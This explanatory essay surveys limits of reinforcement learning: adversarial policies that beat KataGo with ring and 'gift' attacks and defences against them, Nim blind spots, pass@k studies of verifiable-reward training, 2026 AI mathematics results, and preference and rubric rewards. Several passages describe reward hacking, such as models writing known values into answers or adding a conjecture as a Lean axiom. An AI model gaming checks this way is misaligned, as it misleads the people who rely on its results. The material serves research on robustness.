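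*AgentGarten* presents this in its summary as a large gain in learning efficiency, but cautions in the main text against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The older players had to discover that a ramp was useful for climbing, while the newer ones only had to work out how to move a particular ramp to a particular wall. That was still an achievement, since they could see only images. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried again. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which would make it even harder to tell discovery from recall.

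The same method gave mixed but encouraging results in four other worlds. The time two cars needed to swap ends of a one-lane bridge fell from 71 to 41 seconds over four rounds. A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. Each round had only one game, so it is difficult to say how much of this was learning rather than luck.

### Can a generator produce a real surprise?

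Every generator used in these experiments varies things that its designers had thought of. The robot hand trained with many levels of friction because its designers had listed friction as something to vary. XLand's movable objects come in three colours and four shapes, but the generator cannot produce one that burns. A task that was absent from an agent's training can still be of a familiar kind. XLand's version of Capture the Flag, for example, was built from the same conditions as the training games.

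Researchers who work on *open-endedness*, the study of processes that keep producing new things, have several replies. Their best example is probably hide-and-seek, which shows that a generator can do things its designers didn't foresee. OpenAI's researchers wrote the rule that allowed box surfing without realizing that it did. The hiders then faced a new kind of danger that nobody had planned, and they learned to defend themselves by locking the boxes, without anyone having to describe the danger first.

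This is a strong reply, and it shows that competition can produce dangers as well as clever ways to win. But the hiders could learn the defence because surfing made them visible, which lowered their reward, and they lost a great many games first. If surfing had damaged something outside the game, neither team would have had a reason to prevent it.

Another reply is that varied training teaches agents how to adapt, so the exact list of practice worlds matters less than it seems. The robot hand and AdA both support this to some extent. Samvelyan hopes this research will lead to agents that thrive when they meet unforeseen challenges. The evidence so far comes mostly from worlds with the same physics as the training worlds, and from tasks where an agent can tell whether it is succeeding. Researchers have since applied similar self-play to simulated driving, where a wider range of surprises is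 possible.

Language models can also expand the generator by writing new worlds as code, so training no longer has to depend on what a single team thought to include. This would help with many unanticipated risks, because other people may have described at length a hazard that the designers overlooked. A model trained on accounts of house fires could easily add embers to the cleaning robot's practice flats, though someone would still have to make sure that the reward accounted for the damage. There is much less reason to expect a language model to propose hazards that nobody has ever described. Held-out tasks from the same generator can't show whether a system would handle those hazards, but tests whose authors keep the rules secret from the system's builders come closer to doing so.

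## How superhuman Go programs were beaten, 2022 to 2026

The hide-and-seek players learned to defend against box surfing because every successful attack reduced their reward. By the same reasoning, a Go program that has played millions of games against itself should have no simple weakness left. Theory seemed to support this, since mathematicians had proved that idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

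*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Even without search, its network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

### An opponent trained against one victim

The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, which played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When AlphaGo Zero searches, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary used KataGo's network for this instead. It could query that network without limit but had no access to the values inside.

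The adversary started with random values, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore first trained it against an old version and moved it on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

The first weakness the researchers found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under Tromp–Taylor scoring, the rules it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

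A new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

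This adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit corresponds to one simulation in AlphaGo Zero's search. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games even with an impractical amount.

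Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

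### Why self-play missed the ring

Wang and colleagues expected any weakness to be hard to find, because self-play tends to find and correct the easy ones. Self-play seems to have missed the ring because both players made the same mistake.

Suppose KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe during self-play. The copy that owns the ring then doesn't protect it. The other copy could win by capturing the ring, but it doesn't try because it uses the same network, which predicts that the attempt would fail. The ring survives, its owner wins, and training on that result reinforces the error.

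Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern, because capturing a large ring takes many moves that appear pointless until the last one. If an attack needs ten such moves and the program plays each with a probability of 4%, it will play all ten about once in 100 trillion attempts. The adversary avoided this problem because it evaluated rings differently from KataGo and was rewarded only for beating KataGo.

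Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) offer a similar explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They suggest that playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way discourages exploration, so the program settles on a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits what happened when KataGo's developers added rings to its training.

### What the proofs leave out

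Game theorists measure weaknesses of this kind by a policy's *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against the policy π, the maximum runs over all possible opponents, and v is the opponent's expected result if both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent does best by always playing paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the player's exploitability is 0.25.

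In Go, v is also 0 if the players take each colour equally often. An adversary that wins 97.3% of such games averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 per game, out of a possible 1. KataGo's true exploitability at that level of search is at least this high, because a better adversary may exist. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions.

The proofs concern procedures such as *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these procedures bring exploitability towards zero. But the proofs assume that players find an exact best reply every time and can adjust their play in one position without changing it in another. KataGo's training only shifts the network towards somewhat better moves. The network also has far fewer adjustable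 values than Go has positions, so it must evaluate most positions by their resemblance to others, and rings resemble groups that really are safe.

Playing only recent copies also departs from the proofs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's latest choice can cycle through the same three moves forever. Some researchers had argued that this cycling fades in Go as players get stronger, but the adversary's wins over KataGo show that it does not disappear.

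### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits. The network could evidently learn to handle ring attacks once its training included them. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it was soon winning 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

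Tseng and colleagues attacked networks with more than twice as much of this training, and tried two other defences:

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
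| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Search still offered some protection. The ring attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research group FAR.AI. The 56% in the table comes from a different adversary and a later network, so it does not show that more search made KataGo weaker.

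In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The exchange would not have benefited KataGo even without this rule. One of the network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids, so KataGo had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

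In the repeated defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least a little search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the adversaries kept finding new rings, which differed mainly in size, location and the stones inside. A person would hardly notice these differences and could defend against all the rings the same way. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general rule, which is to watch how many empty points remain next to the ring.

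The nine rounds still made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far less than the original adversary had won against the undefended program. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and that a more varied population of opponents might help.

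According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two errors that further training could remove, or there might always be another weakness to find. The evidence so far lies somewhere between these possibilities. Most of the reliable attacks exploit the same error in handling rings, which suggests a limited problem. But nobody has managed to remove that error, and the gift attack exploits a different one.

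### Was the type of network to blame?

KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by local clues that fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two out of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable, as the table shows. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

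Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. They played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The mixed network lost 23.9% of them, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every other defence has failed when tested that way.

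Their comparison also complicates the case against self-play, because both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still misjudged rings. Large rings seldom matter in games between good players, whether people or programs, so a network may learn too little about them from either kind of game.

KataGo's training site lists new, stronger networks from March and April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games since 2020. The project rates its networks only by their games against other KataGo networks, so a higher rating doesn't indicate whether a ring attack would still work.

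### Counting blind spots in Nim

In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so nobody can count a program's mistakes. Zhou and Riis avoided this problem in *Impartial Games* (2022, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026) by studying Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Nim starts with several heaps of matches. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins.

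To play perfectly, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in every column. If all the counts are even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making them all even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
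| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd. Removing the whole heap of nine makes every column even, so that is the winning move.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on this game and on versions with six and seven heaps. They distinguish a *champion*, which can win from the usual starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position that could arise. With five heaps, the program gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%, and its value network correctly identified the winning side in about 90% of positions. That accuracy was a little over 60% with six heaps and close to 50%, no better than guessing, with seven.

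Even the five-heap program missed winning moves in some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven matches from the largest heap. The program gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Its search spent only about nine of more than four million simulations on the winning move. The search could not overcome that move's low starting probability, as AlphaGo's search had done for move 37.

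Nim is difficult for neural networks because a single matchstick can change who is winning. Seeing half the board in Go usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim a single hidden heap can make it impossible to tell, so a network can't start with a rough estimate and refine it.

Zhou and Riis tested whether the network or the learning method was responsible. When they replaced the five-heap program's network with a table with a separate entry for every position, the program chose winning moves about twice as accurately. They also kept the network but changed the rules so each player could take matches only from certain heaps. Good play then no longer depended on odd and even counts, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that the network was the main obstacle.

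The programs were small, and Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero could never master Nim. Riis has since found that a network can learn a simple rule for Nim if it is also given the previous position (Queen Mary University of London, *NIM*). This improvement is useful, but it came from a mathematician who already understood the game.

### How much a deliberate attack proves

This account is arguably too harsh on KataGo. Its weaknesses were found by an adversary that played millions of games against it, and a storm doesn't search for a flood-control system's weaknesses that way. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited KataGo's weaknesses before them, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. Its average play also remained far above human level, which is what matters to someone who wants to study Go. Queen Mary University of London says the Nim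 results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

The objection is convincing about frequency, because a trained adversary shows that a weakness exists but not how often an ordinary opponent would stumble on it. But some dangers, such as fraud and computer attacks, involve people who look for weaknesses, and Pelrine needed only game records to learn the weakness in the Go program. A natural hazard can also reach a blind spot by accident, since it can arise in situations that a system has never practised.

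KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win games it went on to lose, which is at least as worrying as how often it lost. A system designed to ask for help when its confidence is low would not have asked in these games.

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, KataGo failed by the measure it was trained on, so the reward was not to blame for these defeats. Even a perfect reward can correct a program only in the positions it reaches, and the Nim programs show that the network may still fail to learn the underlying rule from those positions. KataGo's network also stays fixed between games, so the same trick can work again, whereas a person who had lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating a program while attackers probe it. In Go, at least, each defeat would give such a program a clear signal to learn from.

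## Language models trained on answers that can be checked, 2024 to 2026

Most of what language models write has no definite result like that of a game of Go, but mathematics and programming come close. A computer can compare a final answer with the correct one, or run a program against a set of tests. Since 2024, AI companies have used such checks to train models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

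The training starts from a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking partly at random from the likely ones. A widely used method called GRPO then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
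3. The method calculates each answer's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.6, so a rare success has a larger effect.

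Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all eight answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, because every reward equals the average and so every advantage is zero. A model that is right 2% of the time will write eight wrong answers in 85% of its groups. If it is right once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a correct answer to reinforce.

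A maths problem can be too hard to teach a language model anything. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins even when both play terribly.

### New strategies or better odds

DeepMind's Go programs found strategies that nobody had taught them, and many researchers expected language models trained on checkable answers to do the same. Others suspected that this training only made models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

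One way to investigate is to give the base model many tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate to 40%, the model becomes far more useful to someone who asks only once. But the base model could already solve the problem, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that training gave it a new ability.

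Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve while raising its average score. Suppose there are only two problems:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using a range of maths tests, and made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva maths test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than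 its trained version did.

The researchers also followed one model through its training. Its success rate with one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share it could solve within 256 tries fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

With so many tries, a model could guess the right answer by luck. One of the maths tests comes from AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have about a 23% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Of the six problems they could judge for the base model, five had sound working, compared with four of six for the trained model. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, where an answer must pass every test, and the base models caught up with the trained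 ones there too.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce something new.

Their results are good evidence that ordinary training mostly improves the odds of existing answers. But it is a demanding standard to count an answer as new only if the base model could not already produce it. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave move 37 a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from it would probably have included that move at least once. AlphaGo's discovery was largely that the move was good, which the network's prediction did not indicate.

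### Getting harder problems within reach

An answer can also be rare because it takes many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training can create abilities by making each step more reliable. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Raising the success rate per step to 70% increases that chance to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

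To test this, the researchers invented puzzles unlikely to appear in any model's training data. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two three-letter codes letter by letter, going back to A after Z. Adding A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other puzzles involved encrypted directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained models only on single operations, with 3,200 examples of each puzzle, and then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

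Wang and colleagues looked at the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 tries. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. A model's performance on long problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps.

This extends what the models could do, since nobody trained them on the longer problems. However, a model that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 2%. In the five-step example, a base model with a 0.24% chance of success on each try would fail all 128 tries about 73% of the time, but would have a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues would probably say that the model already had this ability, while Wang and colleagues define an ability as what a model can do within a realistic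 number of tries.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, because it traded performance on these for a higher average reward. This decline was much smaller in the Qwen models.

Cai and colleagues took a different approach to problems that give no learning signal. They gave a model 256 tries at each problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose 20 problems near this boundary and trained the model on solutions written with the help of a stronger "teacher" model. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems, and repeated the procedure twice more.

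Across five models and three maths tests, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Individual results varied widely, though. On the 2024 AIME problems, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share from 53.3% to 36.7% for a Llama model but raised it from 23.3% to 36.7% for a Qwen model, so this training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.

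The five base models had 538 failures in total after 256 tries. The new method turned 226 of these into successes, which would leave 312. But the trained models had 350 failures, so they must have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

The method clearly expanded what the models could do, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this unaided, because some of the information came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that training a model on a stronger model's written solutions (called *distillation*) lets it solve problems that its base model can't. Cai and colleagues showed that a small amount of such help, aimed at the right problems, can have a large effect.

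### A few different words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated what reinforcement learning changes inside a solution, using a small Qwen model and 120 AIME problems. Training had raised the model's success rate on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice at each token where the two models' first choices differed.

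This happened at only about 4% of tokens, yet the combination was right 18.4% of the time, enough to recover about 90% of the improvement from training. Much of the effect came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and just making the base model start the same way raised its success rate to 13.2%.

The trained model's later choices were harder to imitate. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, the base model's success rate fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when checking would help, while the fixed rule interrupted solutions that were going well.

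Zhang and colleagues also gave each model many more tries:

| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows confirm what Yue and colleagues found, since the trained model's lead disappears by 256 tries. But the last row shows that the trained model's choices were still valuable. When it made those choices and the base model wrote the rest, the combination kept more variety and solved more problems than the trained model alone. The combination requires running both models at every step, and its lead over the base model at 256 tries could be due to chance. The researchers also say the result doesn't prove that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never have found.

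In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) provide some further evidence that base models already contain useful strategies. On simple tasks such as sorting, they could tell from a base model's internal numbers which of several methods it was using.

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When a model already solves a problem occasionally, training makes success more likely, though the model may lose some rarer solutions. Training can also teach a model to solve a longer problem if it gets the individual steps right often enough to earn rewards for them. If the model never earns a reward for the whole problem or any of its parts, it needs another source of information, such as a teacher's solutions.

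This matters for unanticipated risks because training can reinforce a good response only if the model has tried it and the check has marked it correct. The cleaning robot would have to deal correctly with an ember at least once and be rewarded for doing so. When a danger leaves no time for repeated attempts, the success rate on the first try matters much more than pass@256.

### Searching with an automatic judge

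These experiments all used problems with known answers, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, looks for better answers than anyone has found. Its users supply a starting program and an *evaluator*, a program that runs each candidate and scores the result. Language models suggest changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve uses promising ones as starting points for further changes. The method resembles GenProg's evolutionary search, but a language model's suggestions are much better informed than random changes.

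The evaluator scores AlphaEvolve's ideas, much as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. AlphaEvolve can try very strange ideas because a bad one only gets a low score, and it can identify a good one without a person having to understand it first. But it can't improve anything that the evaluator doesn't measure.

This kind of search works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call a "generator–verifier gap" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An example from outside AlphaEvolve is the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a counterexample is very hard to find, but others can check its formulas with ordinary algebra.

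Even in mathematics, writing a reliable check can be difficult. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has another collection of unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. It removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions. HorizonMath, a similar collection, accepts some formulas if they match a known value to many decimal places. It therefore needs a language model to reject answers with the number written into them, a form of reward hacking. Most open problems also require a proof of a general statement, so there is no single object to test.

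### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid many of these difficulties with Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the agreed axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

A model could still cheat by adding the conjecture as an axiom, or by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, which compares the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

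Someone also has to check that the trusted copy expresses the right question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. One of the others used the word "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, while a third remained open. Each proof was correct, but it wasn't clear which answered Erdős's question.

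### What happened with open problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. It had found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The results of 2026 are much stronger. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, calls the solution of this problem and two others a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. These problems were famous and had been the subject of many papers, he says, while many of the other problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

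On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results by Astra, its then-unreleased model. They came with Lean proofs, which are good evidence that the mathematics was correct. But as SiliconANGLE noted at the time, mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems, and none of the results had been peer reviewed.

A list of successes also doesn't show how often a model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also objected that companies often don't reveal how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped. In the case of the August results, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

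At least one of the ten results may not have required Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, includes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, later proved one of the results in ordinary chat windows. Their users had the advantage of knowing which problem to ask about and that a model could solve it.

### A test with the failures counted

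Epoch AI designed a test to answer these criticisms. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, presented 68 conjectures that were still open in August. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his website because they were interesting and seemed difficult. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve publication in a leading journal.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could use mathematical software and search an offline library of 476,000 papers, but it had no internet access or help from people. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and Comparator had to accept the proof.

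GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%, and the other four models solved none. The rate is low, but the problems were exceptionally hard. Bloom estimates that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. Two successes are too few to measure Astra's lead over the other models precisely. The score may also underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the background results the argument needs.

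In October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors.

Some independent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which records solutions to the 68 conjectures. By 29 October, Epoch counted 17 as solved by AI systems or people. It credits OpenAI's release with solving many of them at once and links to the company's Lean proofs so others can check them. The conjectures are a useful sample because Bloom and Epoch had fixed the list and the formal statements before OpenAI released its results. But the release can have solved at most 17 of them, so they are little evidence of whether the hundreds of other manuscripts are correct.

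The jump from 2 solved conjectures to 17 also doesn't measure how much the models improved in two months. Astra had one attempt per problem and a small budget, while the later total includes every solution by anyone, with no limit on attempts or cost.

### How new are the solutions?

Nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model could not have memorised one. By this standard, the solutions are novel strategies, and they are better evidence of novelty than a high score on problems with published answers. Their originality is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea.

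It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to these discoveries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to advances in several areas, including its initial training on text and reinforcement learning. The pass@k studies used much smaller models and easier problems, so they can't settle the question. The discoveries do show that, in mathematics, language models can do more than repeat solutions people have already written down.

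Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program or proof checker can verify the answer. In the Erdős test, the models were also given exact statements to prove. They did not have to notice a problem nobody had described or decide which of several problems mattered most. Someone responding to a new kind of flood or fraud would have to do both before there was anything to check.

First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, assessed AI proofs without a formal check. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and asked for proofs in ordinary language. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten, so success in mathematics doesn't depend on checking the final proof in Lean. But thirty experts had to referee 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, and they would have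 to repeat the work for every new system.

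## Rewards for work that cannot be checked automatically, 2022 to 2026

Programs cannot reliably judge most useful work, including the ordinary-language proofs in First Proof, the way they can check a proof in Lean. Doctors may disagree about the best advice for a patient, and nobody can run automatic tests on an essay. Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical score for every attempt, so AI developers have based scores on people's preferences, written criteria and measurements of what happens in the world.

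### Learning from preferences

People can often say which of two answers is better even if they can't say how good either one is. OpenAI used such comparisons to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. A neural network called a *preference model* learns to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores 3 points higher than B, it predicts 95%. When a person chooses A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, by more if the choice was unexpected. The score then serves as the reward for a language model, which can learn from far more answers than people could read.

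The people who compare the answers, and whoever wrote their instructions, decide what counts as good. Raters can object to a hazard that nobody listed, for example by rejecting an answer that would start a fire even though the instructions don't mention fire. But the rater has to notice the danger, and the preference model has to learn that the danger was the reason for the rejection. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how these models often learn to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. Adding 10 to both scores also leaves the formula's result unchanged, so comparisons can teach the model that one answer is better than another, but not that both are dangerous.

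These scores are also open to reward hacking. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to errors in how the reward ranks the highest-scoring answers, which training favours most.

### Grading against a list

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model act as judge and decide which criteria each answer met. One version of their reward was

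reward = Σ wc / Σ w

where w is the weight of a criterion, c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over the whole list. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, the rubric might be:

- Essential (1.0): blot the stain instead of rubbing it.
- Pitfall (0.9): do not recommend bleach.
- Important (0.7): test any cleaner on a hidden corner first.
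- Optional (0.3): say when to call a professional.

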